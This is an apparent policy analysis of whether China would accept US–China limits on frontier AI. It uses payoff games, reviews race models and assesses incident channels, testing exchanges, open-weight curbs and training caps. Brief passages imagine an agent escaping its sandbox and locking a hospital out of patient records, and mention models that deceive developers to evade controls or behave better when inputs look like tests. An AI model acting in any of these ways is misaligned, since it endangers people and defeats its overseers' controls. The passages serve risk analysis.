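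## Working out the incentives with numbers

Nobody has offered Beijing an equal limit on frontier models, so its record cannot show whether it would accept one. But a simple game between China and the United States can show under what conditions accepting would make sense. Each country can either restrain itself or press on. Restraint means keeping its frontier training below an agreed limit and letting the other side check. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values.

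### The game

China's payoffs depend on five things:

- L is what China gains from leading alone.
- F is what it loses from being left behind.
- r is the chance of a serious accident that each side adds by pressing on.
- D is the harm to China from such an accident, wherever it starts.
- V is the cost to China of accepting inspection.

Each side that presses on adds an expected harm of rD, where r is the added chance of an accident and D is the harm an accident would do to China. If r is 6% and D is 100, rD is 6. The table gives China's payoffs, with numbers for a base case of L = 4, F = 12, rD = 6 and V = 1.

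| | United States restrains | United States presses on |
|---|---|---|
| China restrains | −V = −1 | −F − rD = −18 |
| China presses on | L − rD = −2 | −2rD = −12 |

If both press on, neither pulls ahead, so L and F drop out, but the expected harm doubles.

If China knows that the United States will show restraint, its payoff is −V if it does the same and L − rD if it presses on, so it shows restraint when rD is greater than L + V. If China knows that the United States will press on, its payoff is −F − rD if it shows restraint and −2rD if it also presses on, so it presses on when F is greater than rD.

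If L and F both exceed rD, China does better by racing whatever the Americans do. It would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, provided that inspection costs less than the doubled risk. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game that believers in the pure race account usually have in mind. The result is the same if rD lies between L and L + V, but in that range China would restrain if inspection cost it nothing.

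If rD lies between L + V and F, the game is an assurance game. China wants to restrain if the Americans do and to press on if they don't, so everything depends on what it expects of them. Let q be the probability it gives to American restraint. Restraint is at least as good as pressing on when

−qV − (1 − q)(F + rD) ≥ q(L − rD) − 2(1 − q)rD,

which simplifies to

q ≥ (F − rD) / (F − L − V).

In the base case, the probability of American restraint must be at least 6/7, or 86%, for China to show restraint too. The table shows that China gains 1 by showing restraint if the Americans do the same, but loses 6 if they press on, so it needs odds of at least six to one that they will.

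Finally, if rD is greater than both F and L + V, China should hold back even while the Americans race, because the danger added by joining them would outweigh the disadvantage it removed. Hardly anyone thinks Beijing sees AI this way.

### How growth and stability change the answer

| Case | L | F | rD | V | When China restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 | 12 | 6 | 1 | If at least 86% confident |
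| Greater fear of instability | 4 | 12 | 9 | 1 | If at least 43% confident |
| Greater fear of exclusion from growth | 4 | 18 | 6 | 1 | If at least 92% confident |
| Greater reluctance to accept inspection | 4 | 12 | 6 | 3 | Never |
| Greater gain from leading | 10 | 12 | 6 | 1 | Never |

Fear of instability can raise both rD and V, so it helps an agreement in one row and prevents it in another. Leaders who fear losing control of AI may be just as afraid of letting foreigners into their data centres. If rD rises to 9 and V to 3, China needs 60% confidence, so the agreement becomes easier overall. If rD rises only to 7 while V rises to 3, it needs complete certainty. The Party's concern for stability therefore favours an agreement only if the Party fears AI accidents much more than foreign inspections.

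Of the two growth parameters, the gain from leading determines whether an agreement is possible at all, and the fear of being left behind determines how much trust it takes. In this model, that fear alone never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, however large it is, although people who call AI a prisoner's dilemma often argue from how terrible it would be to lose. It can, however, push the required confidence so close to 100% that the difference between the two games hardly matters.

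China is already behind, which slightly weakens the case for racing. If it would still lose 2 from lagging when both sides race, racing protects it less, and the confidence it needs in the base case falls from 86% to 80%.

The result is very sensitive to the risk of an accident. In the base case, each extra point of rD lowers the required confidence by 14 percentage points. If the harm is 100 and the added risk is 3%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the added risk is 13%, China should restrain itself whatever the Americans do. Informed people disagree about the risk by far more than ten percentage points, so the game can't forecast what Beijing will do and is more useful for working out which evidence should change a forecast.

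### Which evidence bears on which number

State spending and plans are the best evidence on L. Beijing treats AGI as something to explore, and a close follower gets most of the economic benefit, which both suggest that L is modest. Military purchases suggest that it is higher. In the base case, L only has to rise above 5 to rule out restraint, so even a modest turn towards AGI in state policy could matter.

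F covers both lost growth and dependence on a rival that can cut off supplies. American chip controls raise F, and it would also rise if American companies kept their best models to themselves. Beijing's refusal of H200 chips suggests that it will accept a somewhat larger gap now to be less dependent later. This is evidence that F is high over the long run, which makes China harder to reassure.

rD depends on how dangerous Beijing believes frontier AI to be, whether or not that belief is correct. The standards committee's pages on models that escape their tests suggest that concern is rising, but the lack of binding rules on frontier laboratories suggests that it is still limited. Fear of unemployment adds little to rD, because Beijing can deal with job losses without Washington's help.

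V is probably high for anything that involves foreign inspectors. China stayed out of the Seoul statement on risk thresholds, and its officials have restricted travel by AI researchers to protect secrets. In the base case, China would need 75% confidence without inspection and 86% with inspection at V = 1. But the Americans would presumably be open to inspection as well, which should raise China's confidence. If that confidence rose by less than 11 percentage points, inspection would make restraint less likely.

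### How far Beijing could trust American restraint

Washington's statements in 2026 give Beijing little reason for confidence. Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Bessent has been friendlier, but he told his New York audience in November to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. In the interview where he announced the understanding on military AI, he also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, Rediff reported.

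Washington's conduct has been more mixed. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls, including the approval of the H200, as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. The rule of 16 November weakens that argument. The rule is also a poor test of American restraint, because a government can deny chips to a rival whether or not it would limit its own laboratories. For Beijing, though, the rule raises F and lowers q, and both changes make restraint less attractive.

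Beijing also has to guess who speaks for the American government. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing* (2025) describes Chinese officials who left meetings with Trump or Bessent thinking they had a plan, then were surprised by new restrictions from another department, usually Commerce. By late 2025 they believed they were dealing only with the "good cops". That belief looked wrong a year later, when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the departments run by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had helped draft the November rule. In the same article, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says Chinese officials see divisions inside the administration behind the new curbs, which gives them a reason to stay close to Trump himself.

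Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and a limit on frontier AI would have to last longer than that. Chinese leaders will remember that he withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, less than three years after his predecessor concluded it.

American companies and scientists have been more encouraging. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported Amodei's call to pace frontier AI, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. The government's contribution was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in late September. The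 accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company that wants to slow down if its competitors do may well comply with a treaty, but Beijing cannot infer from this that there will be one.

For a rough estimate, suppose Washington signs a limit with inspections. Beijing might put the chance that Trump keeps to it at 85%, that his successor does at 75%, and that no American company secretly breaks it at 90%. If these are independent, Beijing's confidence that the limit will hold is 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 57%. But if Beijing sees a 15% chance that Washington will sign in the next few years, its confidence today in American restraint is 0.15 × 0.57, or about 9%.

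These are guesses, and one could reasonably halve or double the estimated chance of a signature. Even so, 9% is so far below the thresholds in the table that China has no reason to restrain itself alone, hoping the Americans will follow. After a signature, 57% would be enough if Beijing feared instability as much as in the second case, but not in the base case. Fear of an accident would therefore matter most once the US had made an offer.

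Some American specialists expect no such offer. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side then sees a prize within reach, so L is large for both in the game. Washington must also decide how far to trust Beijing, whose 2015 promise on commercial hacking held for about two years.

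### What other models of the race find

In a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Each team has a reason to cut safety a little to get ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers also move faster, but a setback falls on the developer that caused it. That assumption fits a failed product better than an escaped AI system, which could harm a country that had been careful.

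*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, comes closest to the game above. Two countries develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to get there receives A, the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of winning. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the expected gain from accelerating is 2 before subtracting c. If c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, it is an assurance game (the paper's term is "coordination game"), and by the same reasoning as before, each country needs to be 2/3 (67%) confident that the other will stay at the baseline.

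In their model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already racing therefore gives up no safety by joining in, so a mutual race is always a stable outcome. In the game above, each side adds its own risk, so a China that feared an accident enough would stay out of the race. Which assumption is better depends on the kind of accident. One escaped AI system may do as much harm as two, but an escape is more likely when two laboratories are hurrying than when only one is.

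The RAND study supports the priorities account more strongly when the countries choose again each year and earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. With c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if played once. In the repeated game, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, mutual restraint is stable if steady development earns a country just 0.11 more per year than a sprint would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. A government that makes its money from AI in factories and thinks AGI is distant could easily meet the lower figure. It would find restraint much harder to justify if it came to believe AGI was a year or two away.

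Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, deal with unequal rivals, which matters for China as the one behind. In their model a country pauses, provided that the other does, if it thinks the cost of losing control of superintelligence, measured against the value of winning safely, is at least

W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1.

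W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The safety of a country that races is s, set at 0.85 to reflect a 15% risk of catastrophe, and σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equal rivals would each pause if a catastrophe were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one country has an 80% chance of winning, it would agree to pause with hardly any fear of catastrophe, but the country behind would agree only if a catastrophe were at least 3.1 times as bad as winning is good. If second place is tolerable, with W at 0.5, the threshold for the country behind drops to 1.1. The belief that second place is tolerable, which makes China a relaxed follower, would therefore also make it more willing to pause.

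Their conclusion that a moratorium may be closer than people assume rests on weaker evidence. They use American opinion polls, open letters and Western safety institutes to infer that fear of losing control is rising, but say little about what Chinese leaders think. Two of the seven also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe, though their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra.

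*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the premise used to justify a race to superintelligence, that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also makes the race likely to provoke a war between great powers, a loss of control or the undermining of democracy at home. It concludes that a government that believes the premise should see a problem of trust and not a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is persuasive about the danger, but the conclusion needs more support, because the premise raises L and F as well as D, and the game depends on which of them rises more.

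*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts figures on that comparison. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement becomes possible once the risk of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The essay treats the rest as a matter of verification and assurance, but that can be most of the problem. Suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad. When the risk is barely above the 10% threshold, each side has to be almost certain that the other will keep the agreement. At a risk of 11%, each would have to be about 90% sure, and at 20%, about 44% sure.

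Most of these models have each player choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh let two companies adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at its own pace. The danger depends on how far the leading company is ahead of safety research. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing, or moving at the speed of safety research, is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen, much as in an assurance game. Racing together is worse than pacing together if the yearly chance of disaster exceeds the profit growth that the companies give up by slowing down. For example, if profits grow by 20% a year with racing and 10% with pacing, racing is worse when the chance of disaster exceeds 10% a year. By the same reasoning, a government that badly needed growth would accept more danger. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but think that their results might also apply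 to the United States and China.

The models give different results on openness. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, knowing a rival's progress can make an accident more likely, because a team that sees a close competitor takes less care over safety. For Fudenberg and Koh, hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a side that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Both can be right, since information about a rival is dangerous without an agreement but necessary to maintain one. Beijing could therefore sensibly keep its laboratories secret today and open them under a treaty.

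### What the game leaves out

China and the United States will face this choice many times. If each can punish cheating later, restraint may be the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. When L = 10, China presses on if the game is played only once. If the game is repeated, China gains 5 by cheating in the first round but loses 11 in every later round, because the Americans then press on too. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round after each one is at least 31%. If the Americans need two rounds to notice the cheating, the chance has to be at least 56%. Neither figure applies if one round of cheating would win the race for good, as the dominance doctrine holds.

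The game also doesn't allow for safety improving while the players wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes such improvement but assumes that everyone learns at the same rate. In reality, a government may think its own laboratories are safer, which gives it an extra reason to develop advanced AI first, in the sincere belief that it is protecting everybody.

The game also treats China as a single decision-maker. Economic planners may rate the downside of inspection at 1 and the security services at 3, in which case the planners would favor the agreement and the security services would oppose it. The outcome depends on the ratings of whoever can block the decision. Xi can overrule both groups, but he relies on them to tell him how risky the technology is and what an inspector might see. The US government has the same problem, though its disagreements are more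 public and elections complicate them further.

A third country that races regardless adds the same accident risk to every cell of the table, so that risk alone doesn't change what China should do. The third country matters if it could overtake China and the United States while they hold back. In the base case, an extra loss of more than 1 from this possibility would be enough to end the agreement. China and the United States have most of the world's advanced computing power, so being overtaken is a distant worry for very large training runs, but it would be a nearer one if cheaper methods spread.

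The most immediate omission from this calculation is companies. The American government can keep its promise only if the laboratories under it comply. If there are four leading laboratories, and each independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is 81%, below the 86% that China needs in the base case. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons for going too fast: impatience, indifference to harm to others, and the wish to beat a competitor. An agreement between governments can address the last two, but a company short of money may still be impatient. Beijing could probably make its few frontier developers comply. Washington has so far asked its own developers for voluntary promises, and would need a law before it could offer China much more.

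## Which arrangements fit China's priorities

Washington has never offered Beijing equal limits on frontier models, but the two governments are working on several smaller arrangements. Five questions help to predict how Beijing would respond to any proposal:

1. What would it cost China in growth, through lost sales, slower adoption or delays for its companies?
2. Would it make social stability, as the Party understands it, easier or harder to maintain?
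3. Which Party, military or company secrets would outsiders see?
4. If one side broke its promise, could the other tell?
5. What would the United States have to give, and could a president deliver it?

A bad answer on secrets usually rules out a proposal, because the Party won't risk its own security for slightly higher growth. A bad answer to the fourth question may make a proposal easier for Beijing to sign, because nobody can check whether it keeps its promise, but that also makes the promise less useful to Washington. It therefore helps to ask separately how likely Beijing is to accept a proposal and how much would change if it did.

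### An agent in a hospital network

The two governments have already agreed to an incident channel but haven't said publicly how it will work. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an agent that looks for security holes. The agent escapes its sandbox, gets into an Ohio hospital's network and locks staff out of patient records. The hospital notices within an hour. By the next day, American investigators have traced the intrusion to Shenzhen, but they can't tell whether it was an accident, a crime or the work of Chinese state security.

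The company first has to tell its own government about an incident. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, says both countries need rules that require major AI companies to report serious ones. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. But those rules mainly cover harm to networks in China, so a company whose AI agent damaged a foreign hospital might have no clear duty to report it.

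The American rules have gaps too. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the law's triggers require harm to have already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's computer systems and nobody was hurt, its developer might not have to report it. Any report would go to a California state office, which has no obvious way to reach Beijing.

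Companies also need a reason to report incidents honestly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats enforcement, anonymity and what happens after a report as separate choices. Aviation investigators look into near misses without assigning blame. A Chinese company that expected regulators to close its service if it reported an incident would be tempted to delete the logs.

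The next decision is when to alert the other country. Triolo's likely trigger is an agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would catch the Ohio case early, along with many trivial ones. If agents caused 200 such intrusions a year and two did serious harm, Triolo's trigger would produce about four alerts a week and Chan's two a year. Officials might soon ignore alerts as frequent as Triolo's, but Chan's would come too late to help the hospital.

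Gomez and colleagues propose an approach between the two. They sort incidents into "escalate", "alert" and "discard", and immediately escalate a few dangerous events, including a developer's loss of control, even if no one has been harmed. They also add together small incidents with the same cause, so an agent that slightly disrupted ten clinics could still count as serious. In their test of ten cases, they classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the discarded cases involved military targeting, which they exclude because existing laws also exclude it. A US–China channel would need to cover military incidents, since a stray agent in a naval hospital would be especially easy to mistake for an attack.

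Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, has proposed that the two countries adopt shared terms for AI risks and shared levels of response. His scheme suits the hospital case because it separates how serious an incident is from whose fault it was. The levels might look like this (the examples and deadlines are illustrative, not his).

| Level | Example | Who hears, and how soon |
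|---|---|---|
| Near miss | An agent reaches a foreign server but does no damage | Technical staff, in a monthly summary |
| Serious | An agent is active inside a hospital, or its developer can't stop it | Duty officers, within six hours |
| Critical | People die, several hospitals fail, or an agent reaches a power grid or nuclear command system | The leaders' offices, within one hour |

The last row follows Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who thinks both leaders should hear quickly about incidents involving nuclear command or similarly critical systems. She also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The country the agent came from knows most about an accident and should send the alert, but the victim's country usually learns of a criminal attack first, so its message would be a request for help.

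An alert about the Ohio agent would need to include when it escaped, which addresses it used, whether it was still running and how to block it. The Chinese side could withhold the model's design, its training data and perhaps the company's name. Sharing the security hole it used is harder, because the hospital needs to know about it but a spy agency could use it to get into other hospitals. Chinese rules from 2021 also restrict companies from giving details of unpublished holes to foreigners other than the maker of the affected product. Beijing would have to create an exception or pass the information to the manufacturer. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

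Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff to answer it, perhaps in existing safety institutions. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose putting a coordinating group above subgroups of technical, industry and cybersecurity specialists, and having them review incidents afterwards. They model this on a maritime agreement between the two countries' armed forces, which has lasted partly because its scope is narrow and its meetings are regular.

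A staffed line can still fail. Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that during the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the Chinese military did not take a call from the US defence secretary on a crisis line. A duty officer may be afraid to speak before his superiors have agreed on a position. The two sides could reduce this problem by letting staff confirm receipt and say whether the agent had been stopped, without commenting on blame.

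Silence would become more alarming once the channel existed. Suppose American officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose they also expect Beijing to send an alert after 80% of accidents and, as cover, after 20% of attacks. An alert would then lower their estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to 20%, but silence would raise it to 80%. So a channel that Beijing used only when convenient could be worse than no channel.

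The channel would hardly slow China's economic growth. Early warning of an American agent in a Chinese hospital would help the Party keep order, but an alert about a Chinese agent might leak and embarrass officials at home. Beijing will probably staff the channel and readily use it to complain about American agents, but it is much less certain that it would report its own.

### Human control of military decisions

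Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A short written version would suit Beijing well, because it would hardly affect growth and the Party wants to keep the decision to start a war in its own hands. Washington would also concede little, since a Pentagon directive already requires that weapons let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

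The promise is hard to check because a drone that waits for permission looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn the first into the second. Each side's inspectors would have to read the code in the other's weapons, which neither military would allow. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies. He also thinks that without defined limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

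Chinese scholars have suggested expanding the nuclear pledge gradually. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes extending it to other strategic systems and asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. A list of decisions reserved for humans could start with attacks on early-warning satellites and on the other country's nuclear forces. Commanders rarely have to make these decisions in seconds, and Xi would presumably want to make them himself. Beijing would be less willing to accept a list that included every drone strike.

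### Exchanging methods for testing models

Bessent expects the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release, but China has not confirmed this. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think this should be a regular exchange between specialists, not a negotiation in which each side adopts safeguards in return for the other's. Each side would explain how it tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, and whether they could fail in ways that damage infrastructure.

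This arrangement requires little of Beijing. Chinese officials could leave out the political tests, and no foreigner would have to enter a Chinese laboratory. Chinese companies could use tests that others have paid to develop, and could more easily reassure foreign customers. The Party would gain better ways to find models that escape control.

Some test material is itself dangerous. Questions that test whether a model can help make a pathogen, for example, also reveal which steps are difficult. The two sides could keep such questions secret and instead discuss methods, such as how to identify a model that behaves better when its input looks like a test. They could also each run their own tests on the same Chinese open-weight model and compare scores. Anyone can download such a model, so neither side would have to share a proprietary one.

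The choice of delegates may be the biggest obstacle. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 Geneva talks went badly because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Trade negotiators lead both sides of the new dialogue, which could cause the same trouble. If Beijing sends testers, both sides will probably get something useful from the exchange, though neither will have to slow down because of what it learns.

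### Action against criminals and terrorists

Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 specialists to rate twelve topics for AI talks by how feasible and how valuable progress would be. The combined ratings were highest for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and a renewal of the lapsed discussions on nuclear risk. But the former officials in the group gave only two topics better than even odds: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The sample is very small and was drawn from Kimmel's contacts and referrals. Seven of the 13 were former US officials, so the ratings are better evidence of American experience than of Chinese intentions.

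Repairing software flaws is attractive because Chinese and American banks, hospitals and telephone networks use much of the same code, so a repair protects both economies. It also reveals few secrets. The most capable American models would be the best tools for the work, but Washington doesn't want China to have them. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo's view that granting such access is now "politically radioactive". American companies could still send China the repairs without giving it access to the models.

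The US and China could start cooperating against bioweapons by both requiring firms that make DNA to order to check customers and refuse dangerous sequences. A terrorist then couldn't simply order from the laxer country. The checks would cost the firms some money but wouldn't slow AI development. Either government could place test orders to see whether the other's firms were following the rule.

Sharing information about suspects would be harder because the two governments disagree about who is dangerous. Beijing has called exiled activists terrorists, and it can count political organising as malicious use. If Beijing asked for the chat records of a Uyghur activist in Virginia, the American side would have to refuse. An agreement would need to name particular acts, such as making a nerve agent or attacking a hospital, and exclude political activity.

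Narrow cooperation on biology and software repair fits China's priorities well. Bessent's promised protocol for keeping capable models away from criminals fits them less well, because Chinese companies publish their models. The Straits Times reports that he has since complained that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

### Limits on releasing dangerous open-weight models

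Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open weights get foreign companies to use Chinese technology, bring customers to Chinese cloud services and attract investors' attention to start-ups. They also undercut expensive American models. Because users can run downloaded models on their own machines, Chinese companies, which are short of chips, can serve more people while keeping their chips for training. China's domestic AI Plus initiative also relies on open-weight models.

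The drawback is that nobody can recall a published model. A flaw that causes 10 million yuan of damage a month would cost 10 million if a company runs the model on its own servers and fixes the flaw after a month, but 360 million if people keep using downloaded copies for three years.

Webster doubts the common expectation that Beijing will stop open releases because dissidents could use them. The largest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to reach a mass audience in China would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for Beijing to stop them. American and British government testers had rated recent Chinese models far behind in offensive cyber abilities, which may help explain why Beijing had tolerated their release.

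By July 2026 officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). That month Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and guard against loss of control. In October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the most advanced models.

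The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, if their developers trained them on "important data", and models that rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds a test of 10^26 computing operations and lists the criteria separately, so it is unclear how many a model would have to meet. Foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps. The draft also exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

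The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It is also protecting valuable technology, and the two motives lead to different rules. A government worried about attacks would test what each model can do, since a small model trained for biology could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. The reported criteria of size, computing and rank better fit a government worried about theft, which would control its largest and best models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as Beijing showing that it could cut off the supply while choosing not to.

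Even this draft worries Chinese companies. Moonshot and Z.ai share revenue with American cloud providers that host their models, and these deals may involve sending the weights abroad. Xataka's *Entre expandir sus modelos de IA por todo el mundo o protegerlos* warns that the two companies could lose business if the rules cover such deals.

Beijing could nevertheless build on the draft. Officials could require a company to offer a new model only through its own servers for three months while testers looked for serious cyber and biological risks, then allow publication if the model passed. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that would cost China 50 billion yuan, an expected loss of 1 billion yuan. If testing prevents four fifths of such attacks, it is worth 800 million yuan, and Beijing should accept the delay if it costs less than that. But if most of the victims would be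 abroad, the benefit to China is smaller, and Beijing may allow publication without the delay. An agreement with the United States could correct for this, because each country would gain protection from the other's releases.

It would also be unusually easy to monitor, since anyone can see when a company publishes a model, so inspectors wouldn't need to enter a data centre. An employee could leak the weights anonymously, but testers could often recognise the model from its behaviour.

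The greater problem is American pressure. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see demands to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies, especially as Washington encourages American companies to publish theirs. Washington would have to apply the same test to its own developers. Beijing might then agree to delay the release of the few models that fail the test, most likely through separate Chinese and American rules without a treaty. It would almost certainly reject a general ban on open models, which would hurt AI Plus and close China's best route into foreign markets.

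### Verified limits on training

A cap on training would do less harm to Chinese factories than a ban on open weights, but it is much harder to check. Suppose both countries agreed to train no model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in both China's draft export rules and California's law. An H200 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that per chip. To reach the cap in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 chips, drawing about 45 megawatts including cooling. Over a year, it would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts. One of the companies that received 10,000 H200s could reach the cap in about 290 days.

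Satellites can find new data centres, and electricity use and waste heat give a rough idea of their size. But a 45-megawatt site that trains a prohibited model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Outside observation is most likely to detect very large, rushed projects and least likely to detect slower ones split among several ordinary sites.

Inspectors could also count chips as they leave the factory. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants. Very few factories make advanced chips, so a register of every new chip is feasible. Existing chips are harder to count, because smugglers have taken some into China and nobody outside the country knows exactly how many Huawei has made. The problem grows every year as China becomes more self-reliant and gets more of its computing from factories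 that Washington can't monitor.

Inspectors could use a register to locate chips, but they would still need to know what the chips were doing. Researchers have proposed that companies save snapshots of a model during training, along with a log of the data and code. An inspector would then rerun a random stretch of the training to see whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. Inspectors may need to check only a small share of the chips. If 5% of the registered chips are working on a forbidden model and a check always exposes such a chip, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. These checks would not find chips that were left off the register.

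This method is still unproven at the scale of a frontier laboratory, and it requires access to the data and code that companies most want to hide. Both sides might accept a sealed machine that ran the check and reported only pass or fail, but they would then have to trust the machine. China's regulators have already alleged that Nvidia's chips have security flaws, so they would be very unlikely to accept American monitoring devices without taking them apart.

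Both governments have good reasons to refuse inspectors. Chinese data centres may hold police and military systems, and an inspection could reveal smuggled chips or how well Huawei's chips work. American laboratories also do military work, and inspections could expose their valuable models to theft. The US government doesn't own these laboratories, so it would need a law to make them admit inspectors. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that nuclear negotiators mostly dealt with threats between states, while AI also involves competing private companies, criminals and systems that may not do what their makers intend.

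A fixed cap would also become less effective over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, companies could stay within the cap next year and build a model that would take three times that much computing today. They could also improve a finished model's results by running it longer on each problem. Negotiators would have to lower the cap regularly and count computing used after the main training.

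The two countries would then have to agree on the level of the cap. If American companies could train with 10^27 operations and Chinese companies with 2 × 10^26, a cap of 5 × 10^26 would restrict only the Americans, so Beijing would happily sign it. A cap of 10^26 would restrict both, but the Americans could keep using the better models they had already trained. Beijing would probably ask for relief from the controls on chipmaking equipment in return for accepting the lower cap. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see proposals for a training pause as covert containment, and compares its position to its nuclear policy, where it prefers to catch up before negotiating.

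Fear of losing control of AI is the main reason to think Beijing might accept anyway. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that support this view, including Xi's July call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI campaigns for a halt to superintelligence and chose statements it found promising. China could carry out most of what Xi called for, such as monitoring and emergency response, without limiting training.

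Washington can't currently deliver its half of an agreement. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and an analyst told CNA that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms has left him less room to deliver on his promises. A treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate. Sentinel's forecasters put the chance that the Senate pauses frontier AI before 2029 at 5.2% without a treaty with China and 19% with one, because a treaty would weaken the argument that America has to race. A serious Chinese offer could therefore help create the American partner Beijing now lacks, but Beijing would have to make the offer first and risk looking weak.

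### Six verdicts

| Arrangement | Would Beijing accept it? | What it would achieve | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
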